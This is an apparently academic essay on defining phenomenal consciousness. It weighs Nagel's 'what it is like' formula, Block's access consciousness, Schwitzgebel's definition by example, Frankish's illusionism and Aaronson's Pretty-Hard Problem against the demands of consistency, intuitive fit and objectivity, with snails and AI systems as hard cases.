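# Defining Consciousness Objectively: Consistency, Intuitive Fit and Objectivity

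## What has to be defined, and the three demands on a definition

Consciousness is the having of experiences, such as seeing the blue of the sea, tasting coffee or being in pain. Philosophers and scientists have never agreed on how to define it, and the disagreement has practical consequences. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, describe a broad consensus that whether something is conscious bears on how people ought to treat it. The doubtful cases include patients with severe brain injuries, fetuses, many animals and AI systems. People who want a definition tend to want three things from it: it should not lead to contradictions, it should agree with what nearly everyone already believes about the obvious cases, and it should let the physical facts about a thing settle whether it is conscious. Every well-known proposal seems to fall short on at least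 one of these demands.

Most discussions start from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which proposed that a creature has conscious states exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their rapid, high-pitched shrieks to work out the distance, size, shape and movement of things nearby. Nagel took it for granted that bats have experiences, just as mice and whales do. But humans have no sense that works like sonar, and a person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only how it would be for a person to behave like a bat. So there is something it is like to be a bat, but humans cannot say what. Nearly everyone would say that there is nothing it is like to be a rock.

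"What it is like" means how things are for the subject. Nagel warned in a footnote against taking it to mean what the experience resembles. Philosophers call consciousness in this sense phenomenal consciousness, which is what "consciousness" alone means from here on.

### What else people mean by the word

People can easily mistake a definition of some other sense of "consciousness" for a definition of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists six senses in which a creature can be conscious and six in which a mental state can be.

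Wakefulness is the most common sense of "consciousness". People who are asleep or under anaesthetic are unconscious in this sense, but sleepers still have experiences when they dream. Conversely, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) suggest in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness* that a frog or a lizard might be awake and responsive without any of its mental states ever being conscious.

Self-awareness is more demanding, since it requires a creature to have a concept of itself. Experimenters have painted spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised chimpanzees and later watched them at a mirror. Chimpanzees aged seven to fifteen usually try to wipe the spot off. Dogs treat their reflections as strangers and slowly get used to them. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block grants that dogs may lack self-awareness but insists that this is no reason to deny that they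 feel pain. Self-monitoring also does not seem to be enough for consciousness. Block, following Georges Rey, notes that an ordinary laptop can scan its own internal states, and no one thinks it is conscious because of that.

People most often confuse experience with what Block named access consciousness, the availability of information in a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compared the confusion to that of a group of experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence, who used a single word, roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. They found source A hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B hotter than A when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. Using separate words for heat and temperature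 removes the contradiction.

Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's original definition of access consciousness, which has three parts. A state is access conscious if, because one has it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for rational control of action, and for rational control of speech. Block later replaced "poised" with "broadcast" because he wanted the functional notion to mirror the phenomenal one as closely as it could, and an experience actually happens, whereas something poised is only ready for use. The word "rational" excludes blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Blindsight patients say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet if an experimenter flashes an X or an O there and makes them guess which it was, they often guess correctly. The information guides the guess, but the patient cannot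 reason from it.

Block uses two cases to suggest that either kind of consciousness could occur without the other. In the first, an imagined "superblindsight" patient has learned to prompt the guesses at will, so that the knowledge that there is an X comes to mind although the patient still sees nothing. This patient would have access to visual information without visual experience. In the second, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill outside has been going for some time. On Block's reading, the person heard the drill all along but gained access to the sound only at noon.

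Neither case is decisive. Superblindsight apparently does not exist, as Block concedes, and the drill example depends on trusting introspection. A 1960 experiment by George Sperling, described in *Consciousness* (Sergent and de Vignemont, 2026), provides better-controlled evidence. Participants briefly saw three rows of four letters and, once the letters had gone, named about four of them. But when a tone sounded after the letters had vanished, participants could name the letters in whichever row its pitch indicated. It looks as though they saw all twelve letters and could report only a few before the rest faded. The rival interpretation is that a late tone can alter conscious perception itself, and the dispute continues.

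Experience and access are different concepts, even if they coincide in every creature that has ever lived. Anyone who defines consciousness as access therefore needs to argue that the definition leaves nothing out.

### Saying what is conscious and explaining why

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a brain performs functions such as discriminating between stimuli, directing attention and integrating information. They may take a century to solve, but we know that an answer would describe a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* traces the difficulty to the apparent fact that even a complete physical description of a creature doesn't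 settle whether it is conscious, since people can seemingly conceive of zombies, physical duplicates of themselves that have no experiences.

Defining consciousness is a different task from explaining it. Suppose someone had a perfectly reliable list of every possible physical system, with the conscious ones marked. The list would show what counts as conscious, but a person troubled by the hard problem could still ask why any system is conscious at all. Conversely, a neuroscientist might explain why human brains produce experience and still not know whether a snail is conscious.

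The tasks do affect each other, because some definitions decide the hard problem in advance. If "conscious" just means "access conscious", the problem vanishes, and those who take it seriously will complain that someone has changed the subject. The problem becomes insoluble by definition if the word means something that no physical or functional account could capture. Rosenthal and Weisberg call a concept of that kind "inscrutable" and object that it rules out an explanation before anyone has found a good theory. They regard the hard problem as a symptom of having no accepted theory yet. They point out that unaided intuition could never make sense of water being H2O either, and that chemists were right to ignore it. *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* makes the related argument that many of the supposedly special problems come from obscurities in the term itself.

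The comparison with water shows that a feeling of mystery proves little, but the two cases may not be alike. Someone who accepts all the chemistry and still asks why H2O is water has failed to understand something. It is less clear what, if anything, someone has failed to understand if they accept all the neuroscience and still ask why an injury hurts.

### Definitions, theories and tests

John Locke's example of gold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses to introduce the subject, helps distinguish a definition from a theory and a test. People once identified gold as a yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible body. That is a definition in the sense used here, because it fixes what the word picks out. Chemists later discovered that gold has these properties because of the constitution of its parts, which are too small to see. Their account is a theory of what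 gold is. The encyclopedia calls this a "real" definition and the other kind "nominal". A jeweller who puts a drop of acid on a ring is using a test, which is a way of detecting gold. The test can be wrong about a ring without casting doubt on the chemistry or the meaning of the word.

With consciousness, the three tend to come together. Rosenthal and Weisberg pair each of the four leading empirical theories with the concept it favours. Higher-order theorists, for instance, start from the idea that a conscious state is one the subject is aware of being in, and they hold that a state is conscious when the subject represents itself as being in that state, so the opening definition already contains much of the theory.

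A separate difficulty is that a test that rarely gives false positives in one population may give many in another. In the command-following test, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and they compare the patient's brain activity with that of healthy people who follow the same instruction. Success is good evidence of consciousness in a human being, but Bayne and colleagues warn that it might be poor evidence in an AI system. Finding out requires cases with known answers, and healthy, awake, adult humans are the only systems about which Bayne and colleagues find general agreement. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can We Measure Consciousness?*, a podcast page, Tim Bayne's ideal is something like a thermometer that one could point at any substance. But a thermometer is only useful to people who know whether they want to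 measure heat or temperature, and the Florentines went wrong because they didn't know.

*Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, by Schwitzgebel, also sets out the main ways of giving a definition. An analytic definition breaks a concept into component concepts, as in "a rectangle is a right-angled plane quadrilateral". A functional definition states the causal role that a thing normally plays, as in "a heart is the organ that pumps blood". A definition by example lists things that the word covers and things that it does not (for "furniture", tables and chairs but not sinks or vacuum cleaners) and leaves the audience to work out the concept. Block doubts that anyone can do better than point to phenomenal consciousness, and Nagel's formula, "what it is like", does not refute that. The phrase is close to a synonym for "experience", so it helps mainly people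 who already have the idea.

### The demands stated exactly

We can treat a definition of consciousness as a rule that classifies any system, at any moment, as conscious or not conscious, or as indeterminate if the definition allows borderline cases.

*Consistency* requires that a definition never imply a contradiction, either alone or together with other claims its holder accepts. Definitions rarely contradict themselves outright, so most problems come from conflicts with those other claims. For example, a person holds contradictory views if they define consciousness as the ability to report one's own states, believe that newborn babies feel pain, and know that newborns cannot report anything.

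*Intuitive fit* requires the rule to agree with ordinary judgement wherever that judgement is firm. For example, it must classify an awake adult as conscious and a rock as not conscious. Where judgement wavers, as it does over snails, the definition may give either answer. Imaginary cases also count if people are firm about them. The encyclopedia's entry on definitions distinguishes a definition with no actual counterexamples from one with no possible counterexamples. Philosophers generally insist on the latter, so a hypothetical superblindsight patient can count against a definition.

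Not every good definition meets so high a standard of fit. Mathematicians need ordered pairs to obey one principle, that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v, so they define ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of what anyone meant by "pair", but mathematicians accept it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of definition an explication, which preserves the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. One could try the same with consciousness, but people don't agree on what that concept is for, as they do with ordered pairs.

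*Objectivity* is the demand that the verdict on a system follow from facts about that system and not depend on who describes it. This demand combines two separate requirements, and some definitions meet only one of them.

One is observer-independence, which means that if two people both describe a system correctly, differences in their language, interests or purposes never change the verdict. Being a table is not observer-independent, because whether a flat rock is a table depends on whether people eat off it, not on its geology. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether such a rock is really a table. If the comparison is right, consciousness may not be observer-independent either. Most people will find this hard to accept about their own toothache, which seems to hurt regardless of how anyone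 classifies it.

The other requirement is readability, which means that someone could work out the verdict from the definition and a complete physical description of the system alone. Readability implies observer-independence, because a verdict that anyone can derive from the same description cannot vary with the person who derives it. But a verdict can be observer-independent without being readable, as Nagel's bat example shows. Nagel allowed that facts about experience are in one sense "perfectly objective", since one person can truly say what another's experience is like. But only a creature similar enough to the subject can understand such a statement, whereas scientists with very different senses could all study the physiology of a bat's brain. So it could be a fact, independent of the observer, that the bat has a certain experience, and still be a mystery how anyone could find that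 fact in the physiology.

### Three simple definitions

Here are three crude ways to complete the sentence "a thing is conscious if and only if...": "there is something it is like to be it", "it says it is conscious" and "it contains a living brain".

Nagel's phrase fits ordinary judgement about as well as any definition could, since people apply it by asking themselves the question they began with. It also contains no obvious contradiction. But it can't be used to determine from physical facts whether something is conscious. A biologist given the phrase and a full wiring diagram of a snail's nervous system would be no closer to knowing whether the snail is conscious. Nagel acknowledged that it is very difficult to say in general what counts as evidence of experience.

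"It says it is conscious" is a much more objective definition, because anyone can hear what is said. Sergent and de Vignemont describe report as still an important working criterion in experiments, where all the investigators can examine the same data, but they add that it is no use for infants or animals. As a definition, it fits intuition very poorly, since it counts a dog with a broken leg as unconscious and a tape recorder playing the words "I am conscious" as conscious. Requiring the speaker to mean it would exclude the tape recorder, but the dog would still count as unconscious. Observers may also disagree about what counts as meaning it, which puts objectivity at risk.

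Having a living brain is the easiest of the three to check, because a biologist can look for one. But it fits our intuitions badly. A person in dreamless sleep has a living brain, yet, as Schwitzgebel notes, people normally suppose that such a person is experiencing nothing. A bus full of passengers would count as conscious because it contains dozens of living brains. Nagel's intelligent Martians would be ruled out before anyone had examined them if their heads held something other than a brain. The obvious repair for the sleeper is to require that the brain be active in the right way. But the natural way to specify that activity is "the way that goes with experience", which makes the definition depend on Nagel's phrase and gives it the same problem.

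In each case, meeting one demand better seems to mean meeting another less well. A reader commenting on *The Nesting Problem* (2020), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, noticed this pattern, remarking that no single consistent definition seems to cover every system that people intuitively regard as conscious. That is an impression, and three definitions picked for their simplicity are weak evidence for it. No theorem shows that the demands conflict. A proof would have to list the firm judgements exactly, specify exactly what a physical description may include, and show that no consistent rule respects both. A single definition that met all three demands would refute the idea, so it should be tested against the most carefully built definitions.

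## Defining consciousness by example, and the illusionist reply

Frankish (2016) argued in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Schwitzgebel replied with one of the most careful definitions of consciousness. He argued that the existence of phenomenal consciousness is hard to deny once people define it without adding doubtful philosophical claims. His definition assumes as little as possible, so it ought to have a good chance of satisfying everyone, if any definition can.

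### Why use examples

Schwitzgebel first rules out the usual ways of defining a word. An analytic definition would need simpler concepts, and he thinks consciousness has none. Even if he is wrong, anyone who proposed an analysis today would beg the question against the researchers who reject it. Functional definitions have much the same problem. Everyone agrees that hearts pump blood, but nobody has established what consciousness does, or even that it does anything. Defining it by its causal role would settle by stipulation a question that is still disputed.

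Synonyms such as "qualia" or "stream of experience" don't help either, because someone who doubts that phenomenal consciousness exists will have the same reasons to doubt that qualia exist. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, complains that philosophers can express many of their supposed problems about the mind only in circularly defined technical terms.

The remaining option is to define consciousness by example. Schwitzgebel compares this to teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left and triangles, trapezoids and other near misses on the right, all in blue pen. She could in principle conclude that a rectangle has to be on the left, or wonder whether a red one would count, but she won't, because eight-year-olds don't think that way. Definition by example works when one category is so much more obvious than the alternatives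 that the learner is bound to pick it.

### The examples and the definition

Readers can produce many of the positive examples immediately. Pressing the palms against closed eyes for several seconds usually produces bright colours. Most people can hear the tune of "Happy Birthday" in their heads or picture the Eiffel Tower. Schwitzgebel adds vivid emotions, such as sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and conscious thoughts and desires, such as a craving for dessert. Dreams and other people's experiences also count.

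The negative examples are things that happen in or around a person that the person doesn't experience. Fingernails grow, the intestines absorb fats and the brain releases growth hormone. Some negative examples are mental. A person who isn't doing arithmetic still knows that six times four is twenty-four, and may intend all morning to stop for lunch at 11:45, without experiencing the knowledge or the intention. An image shown for a few milliseconds and then masked by another can influence what people do later, even though they never see it.

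Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative examples lack. "Obvious" here means obvious to folk psychology, our everyday way of thinking about minds.

The word "obvious" is essential because countless other features fit the same examples. One is being conscious *and* within thirty miles of the Earth's surface. Another might be availability to the "central workspace" that some scientific theories describe. Schwitzgebel excludes these because they aren't what people notice when they think about the cases. Similarly, a language learner who has seen a pink pen, a pink shirt and some cherry blossom doesn't ask whether pink things must be less than six miles wide.

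Schwitzgebel also keeps disputed cases off both lists. Some researchers think people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and others think people feel them only when they pay attention. If consciousness extends beyond attention, at least two concepts fit all the examples: consciousness, and consciousness accompanied by attention. Schwitzgebel says he means whichever concept leaves the dispute open.

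### Room to wonder

Defining consciousness as, say, the ability to report one's own states would avoid every doubtful commitment, but it would define a different concept. Schwitzgebel therefore adds a "wonderfulness condition", which requires that a person who understands the definition can still wonder how consciousness could arise from matter, whether snails have it, and whether it could survive death.

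The wonder doesn't have to last. A student can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis before working out that it never does, since x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is at least 1 for every real x. Similarly, some argument might eventually show that consciousness is a brain process, and Schwitzgebel would bet on something of the kind. He requires only that this conclusion not follow immediately from the definition, which is much weaker than claiming that no explanation could ever connect the brain with experience.

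The definition does assume some things about the world, and it fails if they are false. The concept could be empty, because nothing has the feature that people think they find in the examples. It could be "broken", which presumably means too confused to pick anything out. Or the positive examples could be a hodgepodge. If neuroscientists found that pain, mental images and dreams had little in common, "consciousness" would just be a label for a miscellaneous collection. Schwitzgebel thinks this unlikely, but admits that it is an empirical bet.

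Mistakes about the negative examples would matter less. If panpsychists are right that consciousness is everywhere, even the growth of a fingernail may involve some. The word "consciousness" could still refer to the feature that the positive examples have, even though people were wrong to think the negative examples lacked it.

### Frankish's dilemma

Frankish introduces the problem with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If someone appeared to have this power, scientists could posit new psychic forces, try to explain the effect by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Consciousness also seems anomalous. People have thought that the feel of an experience is private (only the subject can know it), ineffable (no description captures it), and something the subject cannot be mistaken about.

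Frankish aims the dilemma at philosophers who want consciousness to be both real and explicable by ordinary science. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A concept of phenomenal consciousness either includes features such as privacy, ineffability and infallible access, or leaves them out.
2. If it includes them, probably nothing fits the concept, since nothing that ordinary science describes seems to have those features.
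3. If it leaves them out, all that remains for the concept to pick out is whatever disposes people to judge and report that their experiences have phenomenal feels.
4. But something that merely makes people judge that they have phenomenal feels is not itself a phenomenal feel, just as a good trick is not psychokinesis.
5. So the concept picks out either nothing or something other than phenomenal consciousness.

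Anyone willing to go beyond ordinary science can reject the second premise. Dualists, for example, can say that private and ineffable feels exist and that physics leaves them out. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that if everything is physical, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. Tartaglia rejects the view that everything is physical but is still an illusionist.

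The third premise is the one that matters for definitions, and it is the least secure. Frankish doesn't prove it, but asks what is left of a feel after we remove privacy, ineffability and the rest, and doubts that anyone can answer. He has some evidence, since physical theories of consciousness do tend to explain people's judgements about their experiences. For instance, theories that trace consciousness to the brain's perception of its own states might well explain why people *think* their experiences have an inner quality, but it's less clear that they explain the quality itself. Still, the failure of past attempts doesn't show that success is impossible.

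### The case for illusionism

Illusionists agree that awake people, unlike patients under anaesthetic, see colours, smell coffee and suffer toothache, and can notice these states when they occur. But they deny that the states have phenomenal feels. According to Frankish, introspection gives a partial and distorted view of complicated physical states, so they seem to be simple, indescribable qualities. He calls the physical properties that cause this mistake "quasi-phenomenal".

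Frankish borrows an analogy from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle can be drawn but could not exist as a solid object. However, an ungainly structure exists that looks exactly like a solid Penrose triangle from one particular angle. If illusionists are right, brain states are like that structure, and we only ever see them from that angle when we introspect.

The simplest argument for this view comes from Chalmers, who rejects its conclusion. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning UFOs, their belief gives us little reason to think that UFOs exist. Now suppose that consciousness is not physical. Most philosophers, including many who believe in non-physical consciousness, accept that physical causes are enough to explain everything people do, including everything they say about consciousness. A zombie, which is physically identical to a person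 but not conscious, would therefore insist that it was conscious just as sincerely as anyone else. So what people say about their consciousness would be no evidence that they have it.

That argument doesn't refute the view that consciousness is physical, since consciousness could then be among the causes of what people say. Frankish answers this view with a second argument, that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is often that it is an illusion. People could be mistaken about their own experiences, because a mind must represent its states to think or talk about them, and representations can be wrong. People can't use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate, and scientists who look at the brain from outside don't find any feels.

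He thinks it follows that even a remote possibility of error strongly supports illusionism. But how much weight the possibility deserves depends on how remote it is, and most people are more confident that pain hurts than that any particular theory of introspection is true.

Illusionism fits intuition about as badly as a view could. An awake adult with a toothache is as clear a case of consciousness as there is, and illusionists say that the toothache has no phenomenal feel. *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness* (Niikawa, 2021) quotes the philosopher Katalin Balog, who finds the view "extraordinarily implausible". Frankish replies that if evolution has hardwired the illusion into us, we should expect its denial to sound ludicrous. That would explain the intuition if illusionism were true, but it isn't a reason to think that illusionism is true.

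Realists, who think that phenomenal consciousness exists, usually answer that it is the one subject on which appearance and reality cannot differ. A stick can look bent without being bent, but if it seems to someone exactly as if they are in pain, then they are in pain. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, likewise objects that the supposed illusions themselves seem phenomenal. Frankish thinks that the problem lies in the word "seem". If seeming to be in pain means having a state that feels just like pain, then of course anyone who seems to be in pain is in pain. But illusionists mean that the brain *represents* itself as having a painful feel, and they deny that the representation has to feel like anything.

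Some realists go further and say that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, without any representation that could mislead them. But thinking or talking about an experience still requires a representation, which could be mistaken, so any certainty that acquaintance provides would be lost before anyone could put it into words. This is a good objection to claims of infallibility, but a realist could claim only to be very confident.

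Illusionists also need to explain why consciousness seems so rich and vivid if no one has any phenomenal feels. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that the illusion can't consist of beliefs, because experience is much more fine-grained than belief. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, suggests that detailed but feel-less representations could account for the extra detail, and concedes that this is "hand-waving". Until illusionists have a worked-out account, their view is a research programme with a very counterintuitive starting point.

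### Does Schwitzgebel escape?

Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't require experiences to be private, ineffable or immediately known, and his best guess is that none of these doubtful features is always present. So he accepts the dilemma's claim that a concept that includes such features is a bad idea, but denies that a concept without them must refer only to a disposition to make judgements.

He argues that a concept of such a disposition would fail the wonderfulness condition. Snails presumably make no judgements about their own experiences. If being conscious simply meant being disposed to make such judgements, it would follow immediately that snails aren't conscious, and there would be nothing to wonder about. But people do wonder whether snails are conscious, so they have a concept of consciousness that isn't the concept of a disposition to judge, and that doesn't include privacy or infallibility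 either.

Frankish accepts the definition and denies that it undermines illusionism. Illusionists can agree that headaches, dreams and mental images share a feature that growing fingernails lack. They think this feature consists in having properties that dispose people to judge that phenomenal feels are present. Frankish thinks Schwitzgebel has described, in terms both sides can accept, what a theory of consciousness has to explain, and that this is more useful than refuting illusionism would have been.

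The definition does seem neutral in this way. Someone who can wonder whether A is B has two concepts, but there may still be only one thing. For example, one can wonder whether the curve crosses the axis even though the mathematics rules this out. Schwitzgebel therefore escapes the dilemma if it is a challenge to *define* consciousness innocently, but he hasn't shown that the thing he defines is what most realists wanted to defend.

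Niikawa concludes that much of the dispute is about words. A person feels something when they have a headache and nothing when a hair falls out, and even illusionists don't deny this in the ordinary sense of "feels". The two sides disagree when someone adds to the definition of "phenomenal consciousness" the claim that feelings are different from all physical and functional properties. Illusionists reject consciousness in this expanded sense, while their opponents think it absurd to reject consciousness in the ordinary sense.

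A newer objection is that the concept may carry a commitment even when the definition's wording leaves it out. Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, argues that such definitions are "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". The obvious feature that people pick out when they think about pain might turn out, on reflection, to be one that no physical state could have. Similarly, the expression x² − 2x + 2 contains no reference to the x-axis, yet its graph never touches it. If Kammerer is right and everything is physical, the concept applies to nothing, and the definition fails in one of the ways that Schwitzgebel allowed for.

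### The "baltad" objection

Even if everyone agrees that the examples pick out something real, they may not be enough to classify anything new. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, imagines a sheet of paper with circles, triangles and squiggly lines. Someone points to one shape and calls it a "baltad", a made-up word. Nobody could then sort the other shapes into baltads and non-baltads. Anthis claims that no number of further examples would help if the speaker had no rule in mind. One could train a classifier on the shapes to make guesses, but there would be no right answer.

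Anthis thinks "conscious" is in the same position, because people can point to their own experiences but have no rule for applying the word to other things. Anthis uses this as one step in a larger argument that there is no discoverable fact about which systems are conscious.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Schwitzgebel. He gives many positive and negative examples and relies on there being an obvious category that fits them. If every baltad had three straight sides and no other shape on the page did, most people would conclude that "baltad" meant "triangle". They could then use the word correctly even if the speaker had never thought of a rule. Parents teach children the word "pink" without having a rule in mind, and the children can then pick out pink socks they have never seen before.

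But Anthis has a harder case, in which engineers build a sophisticated AI system and understand every detail of how it works. To find out whether it is conscious by Schwitzgebel's definition, they should look for the obvious feature that headaches and dreams share. The engineers know what a headache is like, but they have no idea what that feature would look like in a circuit diagram.

### A snail and an unfamiliar machine

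A defender of definition by example can reply that the examples only have to point at a category, which then determines what else the term covers. Niikawa describes two ways this could work. Two people who see a koala for the first time might decide to call that kind of animal a "hug devil". Which other animals are hug devils might depend on what the two people can recognise as the same kind, or it might depend on the koala's biology, whether or not they know anything about it.

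People recognise their own experiences by having them, and they recognise other people's largely because other people talk and behave as they do. A snail does too little of either for us to judge confidently whether it is conscious. It pulls back when someone touches its eyestalk, but it could do this whether or not it feels the touch. If the word "conscious" had a clear meaning only where we can recognise whether something is conscious, there might be no answer about the snail.

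Biology looks more promising. Perhaps neuroscientists will discover a process that occurs in all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and then look for it in snails. The problem is that all of Schwitzgebel's examples come from humans, however much they vary in what the person is experiencing or doing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the process turned out to be a certain pattern of signals looping in the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. A snail has no cortex, but it might have a similar pattern elsewhere. Every positive example has both the pattern and a cortex, so we can't tell from the examples whether consciousness is the pattern itself or only the pattern in a cortex. The child who learns "rectangle" from blue drawings can ignore the colour because she knows that colour has nothing to do with shape. Nobody knows whether a cortex is similarly irrelevant to consciousness.

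The difficulty gets worse with an unfamiliar machine, such as one that reproduces the organisation of a human brain in silicon and so stores, combines and reports information as people do. This machine has no living nerve cells, while the snail has them but has very little of the organisation. If the relevant category is a kind of organisation, the machine may be conscious and the snail not. If it is a kind of activity in living nerve cells, the reverse may be true. Both categories are natural, and both fit the human examples.

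Appealing to the most obvious feature doesn't decide between them, because people who think about their headaches aren't thinking about organisation or cells. Schwitzgebel also couldn't add a rule to settle the matter. He wants people who understand the definition to be able to wonder whether snails are conscious, and a definition that settled this would violate that condition.

Anthis describes the kind of discovery that would help most. Researchers might find a circuit that all adult humans have unless they are in a vegetative state. When the researchers switched it off, people would report that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. They might then install the circuit in AI systems and find that a system reported experiences if and only if it had the circuit. Anthis considers such a discovery extremely unlikely, but it would remove much of the practical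 uncertainty. Even then, the result would depend on taking the machines' reports seriously, and someone who thought only living things could be conscious would see no reason to do so.

There may still be a fact about the snail. If headaches, dreams and the other examples share one important feature, then whether the snail has it, lacks it or is a borderline case doesn't depend on who describes the snail. The definition would then be observer-independent, but, like Nagel's phrase, it still wouldn't be readable. If several important features fit the examples equally well, even observer-independence is in doubt, because people who picked out different features could disagree about the snail without either being mistaken.

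The definition does much better on the other demands. It fits the clear human cases almost automatically, because Schwitzgebel built it from them. It contains no evident contradiction, though Kammerer's objection leaves open the possibility of a hidden conflict with the belief that everything is physical. It also lets a dualist, an illusionist and a neuroscientist agree on what they are arguing about, which most definitions do not. But it does not settle whether the snail or the machine is conscious.

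## Ordinary intuitions as the test of a definition

Schwitzgebel's examples point to what "consciousness" refers to, but they don't settle whether a snail is conscious. An obvious next step is to look for a general rule that classifies the clear cases correctly, then apply it to the snail. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, called finding such a rule the Pretty-Hard Problem of consciousness. A solution would be a theory that identifies which physical systems are conscious and agrees with common sense wherever common sense is clear.

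Aaronson listed some of the verdicts he had in mind. Most humans are conscious, and so are dogs and horses, though to a lesser degree. Rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria and the digital computers of 2014 are not conscious, or hardly conscious. A room full of people has no "mega-consciousness" beyond the consciousness of each person in it.

The problem is only "pretty" hard because, unlike the hard problem, it doesn't require explaining why anything is conscious. Aaronson doubts that any scientific theory could solve the hard problem, but he knows of no philosophical reason why the Pretty-Hard Problem should be unsolvable. A solution would come close to meeting all three demands on a definition. It would be a consistent rule that fits people's firm judgements, and anyone could apply it by examining a system's physical organisation.

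### Calibrating a definition

Aaronson was criticizing integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system's workings exceed those of its parts. He thinks the theory attributes enormous consciousness to some very simple circuits. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, replied that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people thought it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that researchers can correct common sense in this way only once they agree on what they are measuring, and that they are still trying to agree on what "consciousness" means.

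If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, everyone would conclude that the thermometer was broken. Before people had a theory of heat, the word got its meaning from comparisons such as boiling water being hotter than ice. Trying a thermometer on the two therefore tests the thermometer rather than the water. Physicists later defined temperature in terms of the motion of molecules, which nobody would have guessed from everyday experience, but their definition still made boiling water hotter than ice. If it hadn't, Aaronson says, they should have called their new quantity something else.

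His other example is the continuous function, which is roughly a function whose graph has no breaks. The functions 3x, x² and sin x are clear cases. The floor function, which rounds every number down to a whole number, is clearly discontinuous because it jumps at every whole number. Under the textbook definition, a function f is continuous at a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a.

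The mathematical definition of continuity has some strange consequences. As x approaches 0, sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often, so it is discontinuous at 0 whatever value we give it there. But x sin(1/x), with the value 0 at 0, is continuous, because it is never further from 0 than x is. People can accept a surprise like that, but they would reject a definition that implied x² was discontinuous. Aaronson compares x sin(1/x) to the hard cases of consciousness, such as a fish, a fetus, someone in a coma or an imagined AI, which a formal definition might settle. People and rocks are clear cases, more like x², and a definition has to get them right first.

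Aaronson admits that a definition could pass this test and still be wrong. Two definitions can agree on all the clear cases and disagree about a hard one. For example, someone might define a continuous function as one that, between any two points, takes every value between its values at those points. This gives the right answers for 3x, x², sin x and the floor function. But it counts sin(1/x) as continuous if we give it the value 0 at 0, and the textbook definition does not. Mathematicians could choose between the two definitions because they knew what they wanted the concept for. For instance, they wanted the sum of two continuous functions to be continuous, which the alternative definition doesn't guarantee. People who disagree about whether snails are conscious have no such agreed purpose for the concept of consciousness.

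Still, it is hard to see how anyone could test a definition of consciousness without clear cases. Tononi supports his theory by pointing out that it explains why the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, contributes so little to consciousness. The cerebellum has about 69 billion nerve cells, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people who lose it remain conscious. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum doesn't have its own consciousness, which disappears when a surgeon removes the cerebellum. Most neuroscientists would find that idea far-fetched. But if Tononi may rely on their judgement, his critics may rely on the equally firm judgement that a simple grid of logic gates is not conscious.

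### Matching intuitions and being correct

Chalmers, who commented on Aaronson's post, agreed that the problem was a good one but thought that it combined several tasks. He distinguished four versions:

- PHP1: find a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious.
- PHP2: find a correct theory of which systems are conscious.
- PHP3: find a theory that says whether each system is conscious.
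- PHP4: find a theory that says which states of consciousness each system has.

The first two differ over what counts as success, and the last two over how much the theory must specify. Chalmers thinks the most important task combines PHP2 and PHP4, which means finding a correct theory that specifies exactly which experiences, if any, a given physical system has. A measure of the amount of consciousness would not be enough, since a system that could only see and one that could only hear might be conscious to the same degree.

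On this view, intuitions about particular systems are evidence about the truth, and other evidence could outweigh them. Chalmers suggests that a defender of a counterintuitive theory might appeal to what introspection reveals about experience, or to the simplicity and elegance of the theory's principles.

Aaronson replied that he couldn't see how anyone would verify a theory that gave absurd answers about the clear cases. If the thousand wisest people in the world assured him that a bag of potato chips was more conscious than he was, he would conclude that they meant something else by "conscious" and ask them to explain their discovery without using the word.

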